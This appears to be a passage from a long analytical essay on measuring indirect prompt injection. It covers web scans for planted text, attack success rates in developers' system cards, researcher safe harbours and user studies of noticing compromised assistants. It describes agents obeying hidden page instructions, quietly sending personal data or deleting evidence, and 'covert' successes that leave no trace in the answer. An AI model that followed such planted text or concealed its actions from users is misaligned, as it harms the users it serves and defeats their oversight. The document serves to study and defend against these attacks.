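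How often a person or agent encounters injections also depends on which sites they visit. Injection rates were lower on the 10,000 most popular sites and highest on sites ranked between 100,000 and one million. A person who mostly visits large sites would probably encounter injections on fewer than one in 124,000 pages, while an agent told to search obscure job boards might encounter them more often.

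The paper describes the injections as long-lived because 65.8% of the archived copies from a year earlier already contained one. But this method only traces back pages that had an injection in October 2025, so it can't detect injections that appeared and vanished before then. When the team revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections placed in ordinary page elements were gone. Estimates of exposure based on a single scan need to account for this turnover.

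### How well the planted text works

Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 injections with different wording, each from a different page, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. They gave each model every page in four forms, making 5,200 runs, and checked the answers by hand. They counted a run as a successful injection if the model followed the planted instruction instead of summarising.

| Form of the page | Model followed the injection | Run failed with an error |
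|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, with the page's markup | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The gap probably exists because most of the injections were hidden from human readers. Markup shows the model that a sentence is invisible or sits in a comment, but in plain text the same sentence looks like the rest of the article. The design of the product's page reader therefore affects the third factor, even if the model stays the same.

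The errors occurred because long pages exceeded some models' input limits, and the table counts these runs as failed attacks. Excluding them raises the attack success rate to about 1.4% for HTML and about 0.3% for raw responses, so errors alone don't explain why plain text is riskier. The adjustment may be too small, though, because small models were both the easiest to redirect and the most likely to fail on long pages.

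Small models followed the planted text in 8.0% of plain-text runs, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. Across all four forms, closed commercial models followed it in five of 800 runs. These rates are far below the 81% that CAISI's red team achieved with its strongest attack on an agent. The tasks and models differ, but the most plausible explanation is that most planted text now on the web is crude and not aimed at a particular product.

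The test gave every wording equal weight, but a few templates account for most injections on the web, so 3.9% is not the chance that a random encounter with planted text succeeds. Converting to plain text also removes anything in headers or comments. If the 100 samples included injections in those places, the success rate for text that reached the model was above 3.9%.

Multiplying one page in 124,000 by 3.9% gives about one altered summary for every 3.2 million pages read. This would describe real use only if people picked pages at random from the archive, their assistants converted every page to plain text, and the search had found every injection. An altered summary is also not necessarily harmful. One full of random numbers is annoying, but the user can see that it's wrong. Khodayari and colleagues did not test complete agents, which might be easier or harder to redirect and could do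 more damage.

### Google's 32% rise

*AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes how Google searched several editions of the same archive for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each match was out of place in its document, and then checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because people write so much about prompt injection.

The remaining injections ranged from pranks and attempts to promote a business to instructions to steal data or delete the user's files. Google found only a small number aimed at theft, most of them unsophisticated, and few signs of the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. This agrees with the results of Khodayari and colleagues, but both teams relied on known phrases and would have missed the same unfamiliar attacks.

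Google also reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but doesn't give the number of cases. A rise from 25 to 33 could easily be chance, but a rise from 2,500 to 3,300 would be hard to explain that way if the cases were independent. They might not be, because one person could add the same text to hundreds of pages.

The archive's size may also have affected the result. Google says that each monthly edition contains between two and three billion pages. An edition of three billion would contain 50% more malicious pages than one of two billion even if such pages were equally common in both, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this. The finding is some evidence of growing interest among attackers, but it is too weak to establish a trend or support a forecast.

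*Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, a Help Net Security article on this scan and on a report by the security company Forcepoint, said the web was "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. Neither Google's figure nor the one page in 124,000 found by Khodayari and colleagues justifies that description.

Google's reasons for expecting growth are more persuasive than its percentage. It argues that attackers weigh effort against reward, that agents able to carry out more actions are more valuable targets, and that automation makes attacks easier. If this is right, the first factor in the chain depends on the later ones. A product that is easy to redirect and can make payments will attract more planted text, so an estimate based on today's web would understate the danger of releasing it.

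### Why reported incidents don't fill the gap

Counting reports of actual harm can't replace this calculation. Each report describes an attack that passed every stage, but the reports leave out attacks that nobody noticed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that users of a product report 20 incidents in a year. If victims notice one in ten successful attacks and report half of those, there were 400 successful attacks. If they notice one in 1,000 and still report half, there were 40,000. The attacks that are hardest to notice are also the most likely to get past the user, so the missing cases will differ from the reported ones.

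Companies may be unable to trace an incident even when a customer complains. Kaya and colleagues found that only two of the plugins they examined showed website owners which retrieved text a chatbot had used. With the other plugins, a shop owner would see a strange answer in the log but not the product review that caused it. Publicity can also distort the count of incidents, because a well-known demonstration can lead more users to report odd behaviour even if the number of attacks stays the same.

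Calculating a rate also requires a denominator, the number of sessions in which harm could have occurred. A developer could count these sessions and inspect a random sample, but harm is too rare for a small sample to be useful. At a hypothetical rate of 60 harmful sessions per million, a sample of 10,000 has a 55% chance of containing no harmful sessions.

The developer could more efficiently search the logs for sessions in which the assistant retrieved planted text (2,000 per million in the example) and record how far the attack got in each. This requires a program that recognises planted text, and the program would tend to miss the same careful wording that gets past the product's filter. The developer could estimate how much it misses by having people read a random sample of the sessions it marked as clean. Outside researchers cannot do any of this without the developer's records.

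## Who can test a live product and what developers publish

Only the developer has the records needed to work out how often a product harms its users. But anyone with an account can measure attack success by putting instructions on a page they control, asking the assistant to read it and counting how often it follows them. How much they can learn from that count depends on how much of the product's inner workings they can see. The developer's rules and the need to keep other users safe limit what testers may do.

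### What each tester can see

An outside researcher sees roughly what a customer sees. If the recipe assistant leaves honey off the list, the researcher can't tell whether a filter removed the planted text, the model ignored it or the interface hid the result. The cause matters because a filter that recognises one wording may miss another. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty with closed AI systems in general.

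The developer can look in its logs for the cause of a test result. It knows the product's instructions and settings, and when it last changed the model or a filter. It can switch the filters off and repeat the test, or search real traffic for planted text. A contracted evaluator gets only as much of this access as the contract grants. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, for example, developers switched off their filters at the organisers' request, which an ordinary account holder could not have arranged.

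Many products run on a model that another company supplies, so sometimes neither company can see the whole system. The maker of a shop chatbot, for example, can read its own code and logs but may know little about the supplier's filters. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) point out in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* that researchers who find a flaw may not know which of the two companies to tell.

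### Accounts, lawsuits and bystanders

AI companies' usage policies generally forbid inputs that draw out unwanted behaviour. Breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms of service, so the company can close the account or take legal action. Longpre and colleagues report that companies had suspended good-faith researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A suspension can end a researcher's other work on the same product.

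They also describe researchers choosing milder subjects to avoid trouble, such as attacks on text output rather than on tools. For prompt injection, this would leave the most harmful attacks the least studied. The evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it shows that researchers have these worries but not how many projects were stopped because of them.

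The paper proposes that companies commit to two protections for good-faith researchers. A legal safe harbour would protect them from legal action if they follow the company's disclosure policy, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. To keep attackers from posing as researchers, a company could let universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies, or review suspensions afterwards through a transparent appeal. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but a company can still close a researcher's account or sue.

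Legal protection wouldn't remove the risk to bystanders. Greshake and colleagues avoided this risk by using local files, and Kaya and colleagues avoided it by building a replica, but both setups left out part of the path that planted text takes to a real user.

Developers' rules for invited testing have a similar effect. Under rules last revised in November 2024, Microsoft's bug bounty for its Copilot assistant pays up to $30,000 for a serious flaw and comes with a safe harbour policy. Researchers may set up test accounts, but they may not access other people's data, try social engineering on anyone or run automated tests that generate "significant amounts of traffic".

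These rules are reasonable protections for customers, but they make it hard to measure attack success rates. If an attack works 0.5% of the time, estimating its rate to within 0.25 percentage points takes about 3,000 independent runs, and it is unclear whether the rules allow that much traffic. The ban on social engineering probably also prevents researchers from showing unsuspecting customers a manipulated answer to see whether they believe it.

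### What vendors ask researchers to report

Piao and colleagues examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of security flaws. They found no reporting channel, not even an email address, at 96 vendors (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Of the 14 mentions of prompt injection, ten put it in scope and four excluded it. The paper reports this as a 71% acceptance rate, but ten vendors would be less than 4% of all 264.

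A vendor whose policy doesn't mention prompt injection may still accept reports of it. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI flaws, yet the company had fixed a prompt injection in its programming assistant that let attackers run code of their choice. The figures therefore describe what researchers can know in advance, which is what matters if they are afraid of losing an account.

Safe harbour clauses, which offer testers legal protection, appear in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of the others. If these percentages apply to the 48 policies that mention AI and the 120 that don't, about 54 of the 264 vendors offer such a clause, or one in five. The study covers policies up to August 2025 and excludes businesses that only install a chatbot on their website.

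Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact as a reason for excluding AI flaws, seven said the behaviour was expected, and five excluded flaws that researchers can't reproduce. Requiring reproducibility is understandable, because an engineer who can't make an attack work can't confirm a repair. But an injection that works on one visit in 50 may look irreproducible to someone who tries it ten times, even though it would affect 20,000 of every million visits that reach it.

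Readers can't calculate an attack success rate from even a generous bug bounty, because nobody reports the attempts that failed. They have to rely mostly on what developers publish about their own tests. Comparing the number of bounty reports between vendors can also mislead, since a vendor may receive more reports because it pays better.

### Four developers, four kinds of disclosure

Developers usually publish these results in a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks that comes out with the model. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared the prompt injection results that four developers had published by mid-2026:

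| Developer and system | What was attacked | Attacker | Attempts | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent | Professional red-teamers | 10 in each of 129 environments | Off | 31.5% of attempts succeeded |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent | Professional red-teamers | 10 in each of 129 environments | On | 0.5% of attempts succeeded |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors | Known attacks | A single overall score | Unclear | Robustness score of 0.963 |
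| Google, Gemini 3 | No published test | – | – | – | No figure |
| Meta, LlamaFirewall | AgentDojo's simulated tasks | Public benchmark | Not given | Off | 17.6% attack success rate |
| Meta, LlamaFirewall | AgentDojo's simulated tasks | Public benchmark | Not given | On | 1.75% attack success rate |

Connectors link an assistant to outside services such as email. Unlike with an attack success rate, a higher OpenAI score is better. The score fell from 0.998 for the previous model, GPT-5.4-thinking, to 0.963 for the newer one. If the score is the share of attacks that the system resisted, the share that succeeded rose roughly 18-fold, from about 0.2% to 3.7%, although the change in the score looks much smaller.

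Nobody can rank the four developers from these figures. OpenAI tested against attacks it already knew about, while Anthropic's red-teamers wrote attacks for a browser agent. Meta's figures measure how much a set of filters helps on a public test, and Google claims better resistance without giving a number. Anthropic published the highest attack success rate, but it also ran the most demanding of these tests. A high rate can bring bad publicity, which developers avoid if they publish no results.

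### What the 31.5% counts

The 31.5% is the share of attempts that succeeded, about 406 of 1,290, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which repeats the result for Opus 4.8, explains that a program inside each environment checked whether the attack had worked. It also explains that the company chose environments in which the agent always saw the planted text, so the 31.5% does not account for how likely a user's agent is to encounter such text.

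The risk to users depended heavily on the task and the page. At least one of ten attempts succeeded in 81 of the 129 environments (63%), and about half the attempts in those 81 succeeded. All ten failed in the other 48. If every attempt had had the same 31.5% chance of success, and attempts were independent, at least one of ten would have succeeded in about 98% of the environments.

The model ran inside the harness of Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can use a browser. Anthropic removed the product's safeguards to measure the model's own behaviour, and notes that Cowork never runs without them for customers. Every Cowork session uses probes, which inspect incoming content for planted instructions. Auto mode adds a second program that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

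Two system cards give different attack success rates for Opus 4.8 with safeguards on. According to VentureBeat, the model's original card from May gave 0.5% with reasoning and zero without. The July card for Opus 5 gives Opus 4.8 a rate of 0.08% in both cases, with auto mode on. Out of 1,290 attempts, 0.5% is about six successes and 0.08% is one. The safeguards may have improved between the two tests, but with so few successes, chance could also explain much of the difference.

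The July card gives no success rate for browser attacks on customers who use Cowork without auto mode, who have the probes but not the second program. For Opus 4.8, that rate presumably lies between 0.08% and 31.5%. Companies that build their own browser agent on Anthropic's programming interface get none of the product's safeguards, according to VentureBeat, so the 31.5% figure is more relevant to them.

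### The results for Claude Opus 5

The July card has figures for three kinds of work. The computer-use agent operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard, and Shade is an automated attack tool made by Gray Swan. All the rates in this table are for Claude Opus 5 with reasoning on:

| Surface | Attacker | Scenarios and attempts | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Shade, optimised on earlier models | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
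| Computer use | Shade, optimised on the test cases | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Browser | Professional red-teamers | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | No successes |

The safeguards were probes in the coding and computer-use tests and auto mode in the browser tests. Without them, attacks succeeded at almost the same rate per attempt in coding and computer use, but the successes came from a third of the coding scenarios and only one computer-use scenario.

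The surface also affects which model looks safer and whether reasoning helps, so a single figure for "Claude" would hide these differences. Without safeguards, Claude Sonnet 5 was more robust than Opus 5 in the browser (0.93% against 3.70%) but less robust in computer use (2.25% against 0.54%). Claude Mythos 5 had a rate of 0.45% in coding and 29.7% in the browser. Reasoning lowered the rate for Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

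Small differences in these results may be due to chance. With the probes on, the attack success rate per attempt against Mythos 5 in coding was 0.41%, down from 0.45%, but the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11. The probes are unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. There were only 30 to 40 successes in 8,000 attempts, so a few chance successes in other scenarios would be enough to produce the rise.

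No attacks succeeded in the browser with auto mode on, which led The Decoder to the hopeful headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, although the article notes that the result applies to Anthropic's own software. The result is impressive next to the 3.70% without safeguards, but 129 environments are too few to rule out rare failures. If one in 100 such environments were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would include none of them 27% of the time. Anthropic also doesn't specify whether the red-teamers could revise their attacks after auto mode blocked them.

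Opus 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model either. Anthropic has since published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

### Which comparisons hold up

Readers can compare two models within one of Anthropic's tables because both were tested on the same surface and scored with the same counting rule. The fall from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5 is good evidence that the newer model resists these browser attacks better. Readers can also compare the same model with and without safeguards.

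Comparing tests is risky even when one company ran both. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic reported a rate of 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The later 31.5% for Opus 4.8 is about four times the 8.0% figure, but the two can't be used to judge which model is more robust, because the earlier test used a different attacker, which had 100 attempts per environment, and counted successes only among the attacks that the model encountered.

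The July card does contain one direct comparison between developers, a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. It consists of 1,130 attacks from a new contest with 28 scenarios, selected because they worked on many models. Anthropic gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

| Model | Chance of a success within 15 attempts |
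|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

The Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while the other models ran through their public services, which may have included them. This difference would favour Anthropic's competitors, so it can't explain Anthropic's lead. The ranking also agrees with the Arena results, in which the Claude models were the most robust.

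The size of the lead is less certain. Opus 5 is ten times as robust as GPT-5.6 Sol over 15 attempts, but about 15 times as robust on a single attempt, with attack success rates of 0.2% and 3.1%. Anthropic also warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable, because that model was one of the contestants' targets. The benchmark tests models with a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's browser agent is safer than OpenAI's.

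### For and against testing by the developer

Only Anthropic could have obtained the 31.5% figure, because Cowork never runs without safeguards and outsiders could not have removed them to find out how much of the protection came from the model. A developer can also test a version before release and repeat the test on the next version. VentureBeat acknowledges that Anthropic reported it when Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in coding.

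However, the developer also chooses the surfaces, the scenarios, the attackers and the results it publishes. Anthropic stopped using one outside benchmark because its models had scored almost perfectly on it for several releases. Replacing the benchmark was reasonable, since it could no longer separate good models from better ones, but the company also chooses the replacement, and outsiders can't see which other tests it tried.

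Outside involvement only partly solves this problem. Gray Swan built the Shade attacker and helped build the benchmark, but it sells its services to developers. For earlier models, Anthropic ran a live bug bounty in which outsiders directly attacked what was then the newest model. Anthropic was still preparing the bounty for Opus 5 when the July card came out, so customers got the model before they could see those results. Ideally, an independent team would choose its own attackers, run them against the product as customers use it, and publish the result regardless of the outcome.

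### The evaluators promised in September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations soon signed AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories demand that evaluators control their own reports, have no other significant business with the company and take no payment that depends on their findings. Evaluators should also disclose what access they had.

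Control over publication quickly became disputed. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

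The companies have a legitimate interest in secrecy, since a full account of a successful injection could help the next attacker. But an evaluator could publish the number of attempts and successes for each surface without revealing the text of any attack. Security would be a weak reason for a company to insist on approving those counts.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

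On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

Such a team could use its access to logs and configurations to repeat the browser test with attackers it chose, measure the missing rate for Cowork without auto mode and check how often planted text appears in real sessions. Anthropic promised assessments of its models' risks in its announcement, but these need not include any of this work. By late November, none of the evaluators at either company appeared to have published a prompt injection rate for a live product.

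## How often users are deceived

An independently measured attack success rate for a live product would show how often the assistant obeys planted text, but not how often users are deceived. To measure that, researchers have to test people as well as software. They also have to define "deceived", because a user can miss an attack without being harmed, or notice that something is wrong and continue anyway.

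### Four outcomes for the user

Suppose the recipe assistant can order groceries, and planted text makes it put honey in the baskets of 300 visitors. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Outcome | Visitors out of 300 |
|---|---|
| The assistant's answer mentions the honey | 240 |
| The visitor notices something odd | 90 |
| The visitor realises that the web page instructed the assistant | 12 |
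| The visitor pays for honey they didn't want | 60 |

The first row depends only on the product. The next two depend on what the visitor pays attention to and knows about prompt-injection attacks. Only the last row describes a loss.

User susceptibility here is 70% if it means failing to notice the honey, and 20% if it means paying for it. Neither figure determines the other. For example, ten of the 60 buyers may have noticed the honey but decided that a cheap jar wasn't worth removing. In that case, 50 visitors paid without noticing it, and another 160 didn't notice it but didn't pay either, perhaps because they abandoned the order.

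Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people eleven chatbot conversations, each with one manipulative answer and one neutral answer. Most participants resisted manipulation they recognised as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred it because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. Participants readily spotted blatant cases, such as a chatbot claiming an authority it didn't have, but often missed flattery and politeness. The study probably overstates how much people notice, because its participants, unlike ordinary users, could compare each manipulative answer with a neutral one.

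### Attacks that leave no trace in the answer

A user can't notice an attack in an answer that contains no sign of it. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, call a successful injection covert if the agent's final answer reveals neither the attacker's task nor its effects, and overt if it does. They count each kind as a share of all runs, so the two add up to the usual rate:

attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate

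In most scenarios, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena counted an attack as successful only if one of its two judges found nothing suspicious in the agent's reply. Most of the successes Dziemian and colleagues reported were therefore covert. Most other tests count covert and visible successes together.

Lee and colleagues measured them separately on 949 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. These are the results for a standard attack template that comes with AgentDojo, against agents with no defence:

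| Model | Attack success rate | Covert success rate | Covert share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.83% | 34.67% | 83% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.62% | 29.72% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.02% | 11.80% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.60% | 9.80% | 50% |

On each of the four models, at least half of the successful attacks left no sign in the answer that a user could notice. All four models are from earlier generations, so the percentages may not apply to current products.

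The choice of measure can also change which attack looks more dangerous. On Llama 3.3, another published attack succeeded more often than the template (32.14%), but the agent disclosed nearly all of those successes, so the covert rate was 2.63%. The template's covert rate was more than four times as high, so it would better suit an attacker who needs the user to remain unaware. Lee and colleagues also designed an attack to stay hidden, which had the highest covert rate on each of the four models (17.91% to 38.46%).

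Defences reduced the number of successful attacks but did not make the remaining ones easier to see. Task Shield, which checks each tool call against the user's request, cut the template's success rate on Qwen3 from 37.62% to 11.06%. But 92% of the remaining successes were covert, up from 79%, and on Gemini the share rose from 83% to 94%. This is another case in which the factors in the chain from planted text to harm change together. A user detection rate measured on an undefended agent would probably overestimate how often users catch attacks on a defended one.

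GPT-4o classified each successful attack as covert or overt, based on the user's request, the attacker's goal and the final answer. An attack counted as overt if the answer mentioned something only the attacker had introduced, such as an unfamiliar account number, or described an action outside the user's request. The team told GPT-4o to label doubtful cases covert, which could have inflated the covert rate. To check, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 and two people relabel 500 successful runs. GPT-4o had labelled 198 of them covert, Claude labelled 214, and the two people agreed on 201 after discussing their disagreements.

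The similar totals are good evidence that the judge didn't exaggerate the covert rate overall. They don't show how often the judge and the people agreed about the same run, because a covert run labelled overt cancels out an overt run labelled covert. This matters little for measuring a rate, as long as the errors also cancel out on other models and attacks.

### What a covert success rate leaves out

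Users have a chance to notice an overt success, but the study had no human users, so it can't show how many would. The judge knew what the attacker wanted and looked for it, while someone who asks for a spending summary and gets four paragraphs back may not read the sentence that mentions a password change. If users see only the final answer, they miss at least the covert share of successful attacks. With the template on Gemini, users could have noticed at most 17% of successful attacks from the answer.

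Users may find out about a covert success in other ways, such as from a bank statement or an email in the sent folder. The tests had a single turn, so they couldn't show whether a user would discover the attack later in the conversation. Lee and colleagues list this as a limitation, and they also don't know whether the results apply to agents that show users their intermediate steps. A product that kept its own list of completed actions and displayed it beside the answer could make many covert successes visible without changing the model.

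The distinction works badly when the attacker wants to change the answer itself. In one published run, planted text made an assistant urge a traveller to visit a particular hotel. The study gives this as an example of an overt success because the hotel appears in the answer, but the traveller might well take the recommendation as genuine. The false answers that Greshake and colleagues got from Bing Chat were also visible, but seeing them would not reveal that they came from an attacker.

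### Nine compromised assistants and 303 people

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested what people notice when a compromised assistant is helping them, in what they describe as the first large study of the question. They built a website with nine simulated work tasks, each with its own assistant, and recruited paid participants through the research platform Prolific. Each participant did three tasks in a session of about 40 minutes.

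In one task, the participant played a manager choosing the best job candidate with an assistant whose ranking an attacker had altered. Another assistant exaggerated a patient's score on a depression questionnaire. A travel assistant added $10 to one taxi company's price, and an email assistant sent personal details to a stranger and then deleted the evidence. The team classifies five of the nine attacks as indirect prompt injections. The others target the assistant's memory or its tools, so the results describe compromised assistants in general.

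The attacks had to work nearly every time, or participants would often have been judging an assistant that was behaving normally. Before the experiment, the team ran each attack ten times on GPT-4o, the study's model, and 89 of the 90 runs (98.9%) succeeded. The design keeps the attack success rate close to 100% so that the experiment measures only what happens after an attack succeeds.

Each participant saw one of three warnings. The first was a static notice at the start of the session, like a cookie banner. The second was a small icon and reminder beside every answer. The third was an alert that appeared when the assistant produced suspicious output and stopped the participant's work until they acknowledged it. After the tasks, the team asked whether anything in the assistant's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. The team counted participants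 as having identified the attack if they could also correctly describe what had happened.

The noticing rate was 8.6% with the static notice, 20.0% with the persistent reminder and 25.0% with the interactive alert. The share who identified the attack was 2.7% with the static notice and 17.2% with the interactive alert. Only 24% noticed the static notice itself.

The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others. The rate at which participants noticed the attack rose from 6.3% under the static notice to 40% in a task about cover letters, and from 9.8% to 50% in one about web searches. In the travel and email tasks it rose only to 15%, from 7.9% and 9.3% respectively. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking, since it is easier to spot a strange word in a letter than to verify an itinerary. Some of the participants who missed the attack found the stronger warnings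 reassuring and reported more trust in AI systems afterwards. One said the alerts had improved their "overall sense of safety".

### Tasks or people?

The study's abstract says that only 8.6% of participants perceived the attacks. The other figures in the paper suggest that this is a percentage of tasks. They also disagree about how many people saw each warning:

| Warning | Noticing rate | People, according to the results | People, according to the study design |
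|---|---|---|---|
| Static notice | 8.6% | 183 | 101 |
| Persistent reminder | 20.0% | 60 | 103 |
| Interactive alert | 25.0% | 60 | 99 |

Both sets of group sizes add up to 303, and Li and colleagues don't explain why they differ. The larger set of results fits the sizes in the third column. No whole number of people out of 183 gives 8.6%, because 15 people would be 8.2% and 16 would be 8.7%. But 183 people doing three tasks each makes 549 tasks, and 47 of 549 is 8.6%. The other two groups did 180 tasks each, and their rates correspond to 36 and 45 tasks. The total is 128 of 909 tasks, or 14.1%, which matches the overall rate in the paper. The group sizes from the study design would give an overall rate of about 18%.

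Elsewhere, the paper reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack. This is consistent with participants noticing something in 128 tasks, if those 85 people did so in an average of about 1.5 tasks each. About one participant in seven noticed something in a given task, and more than one in four did so at least once in three tasks. These are the human counterparts of the one-shot and at-least-once rates. If every participant had a 14.1% chance of noticing something in each task, about 37% would have done so at least once, so noticing was concentrated among fewer people than chance would predict.

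The group sizes also affect the comparison of warnings. According to the study design, the team assigned people to warnings at random, which would make the groups comparable. But a random three-way split is very unlikely to produce groups of 183, 60 and 60. If the team recruited the smaller groups later or differently, part of the rise from 8.6% to 25.0% could come from differences between the people. Even if the groups are comparable, the gap between 20.0% and 25.0% is only nine tasks out of 180, which could easily be chance.

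The same caution applies to what Li and colleagues call the expert's paradox, that people with technical expertise noticed problems less often than others. Under the static notice, experts noticed them in about 14 of 207 tasks (6.8%) and the rest in about 33 of 342 (9.6%), a gap that could arise by chance. The data support a weaker claim, that people are poor judges of their own vigilance. About three-quarters of the participants said beforehand that they were confident they could spot problems in AI output, but they noticed no more than the others did (8.04% against 8.89%).

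### What people say about a healthy assistant

Li and colleagues describe no control group that did the same tasks with an uncompromised assistant. Such a group would serve the same purpose as the no-attack baseline that tests of models need. Without it, nobody knows how often participants would have called normal output questionable. AI assistants make ordinary mistakes, and a cautious person might answer "unsure" about any of them. If participants had reported something odd in 5% of tasks with an uncompromised assistant, and did so equally often when they had missed the attack, the true noticing rate under the static notice would be about 4%.

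The identification rate partly addresses this problem. Participants who correctly described the attack must have noticed it, while those who were unsure may have been guessing. The share who noticed the attack is therefore probably between 2.7% and 8.6% under the static notice, and between 17.2% and 25.0% under the alert. These ranges don't overlap, so false alarms alone can't explain the effect of the alert.

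A real product might not achieve the same improvement. The alert appeared when the output was suspicious, and a product can only do that if a program has already recognised the attack. The team knew where all the attacks were, but a commercial filter would miss some and raise alerts about harmless answers, and users who had dismissed a few false alerts might stop reading them. If the filter were accurate enough to avoid this, the developer could block the action instead. Participants may also have answered "yes" because of the alert itself, without finding anything wrong with the output.

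Another doubt is whether the questionnaires alerted participants to the attacks. In the published example, for the cover-letter task, participants first say whether anything seemed unusual. They are then told that one of the letters contained manipulated content and asked how serious this is. It isn't clear whether they saw the second question before starting their next task. If they did, they would have been more suspicious in their second and third tasks, and the noticing rates for those tasks would overstate how often ordinary users notice manipulated content. Reporting the rates for first tasks separately would resolve this doubt.

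Some of the study's explanations also rely on answers that participants gave afterwards. People who thought the output didn't match their expectations noticed attacks in 24.29% of tasks, compared with 6.91% for the others. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a questioning attitude protects people, but participants may equally have lowered their rating because they had noticed something wrong.

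### From missing an attack to losing something

Participants could miss an attack without being harmed by it. Someone who saw nothing odd in the assistant's ranking of job candidates might still have read the applications and picked the right person. The study's two main measures record what participants noticed and could explain, not whom they hired. In the email task, the assistant had already sent the personal details by the time participants could first object, so noticing the attack could have limited the damage but not prevented it.

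Some of the attacks also left participants little to notice. The email assistant deleted the evidence, and participants choosing a taxi could recognise the extra $10 only if they knew the normal price. A low noticing rate in such tasks reflects the design of the attack as much as the participants' attention. To separate the two, researchers would have to record whether the evidence was on the screen in each task.

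*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) measured how people behaved with another kind of hostile chatbot. The study randomly assigned 502 people to one of twelve chatbots. Nine were instructed to collect personal details, using three strategies, and three were ordinary chatbots that served as a control. A program counted the personal details in each conversation, and its counts agreed well with those of a researcher who coded 60 of the conversations by hand.

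More than 90% of the people who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed personal data, while the ordinary chatbots collected almost none. In a separate comparison, only 24% filled in any part of a voluntary form that promised a more personal chat in return. The chatbot result is stronger evidence than the noticing rates in *Are You Sure?* because its control group shows that people did not volunteer the data anyway. But the ordinary chatbots rarely asked for personal data, so the comparison doesn't show that trickery was necessary to get it.

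Many participants protected themselves by giving false details. The team compared participants' answers with their Prolific records and confirmed 40 cases of false information. Of these, 33 involved the two more openly inquisitive kinds of malicious chatbot and only four involved the third kind, which offered sympathy and reassurance. The sympathetic chatbots collected fewer details than the others, but participants considered them less of a privacy risk and gave them more truthful answers. Counting disclosures without checking their accuracy would therefore overstate the harm done by the chatbots that people distrusted.

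These chatbots were malicious by design and ran on a university website that participants had never used. An injected product usually belongs to a company the user already trusts, and its behaviour changes partway through a task the user started. People might tell such a product more because they trust the company, or less because a question about their income would seem out of place when they had asked for a recipe. The experiment by Zhan and colleagues shows that chatbots can get personal details from people by asking, which Greshake and colleagues could only assume in 2023, but it didn't measure how often people disclose them to injected products.

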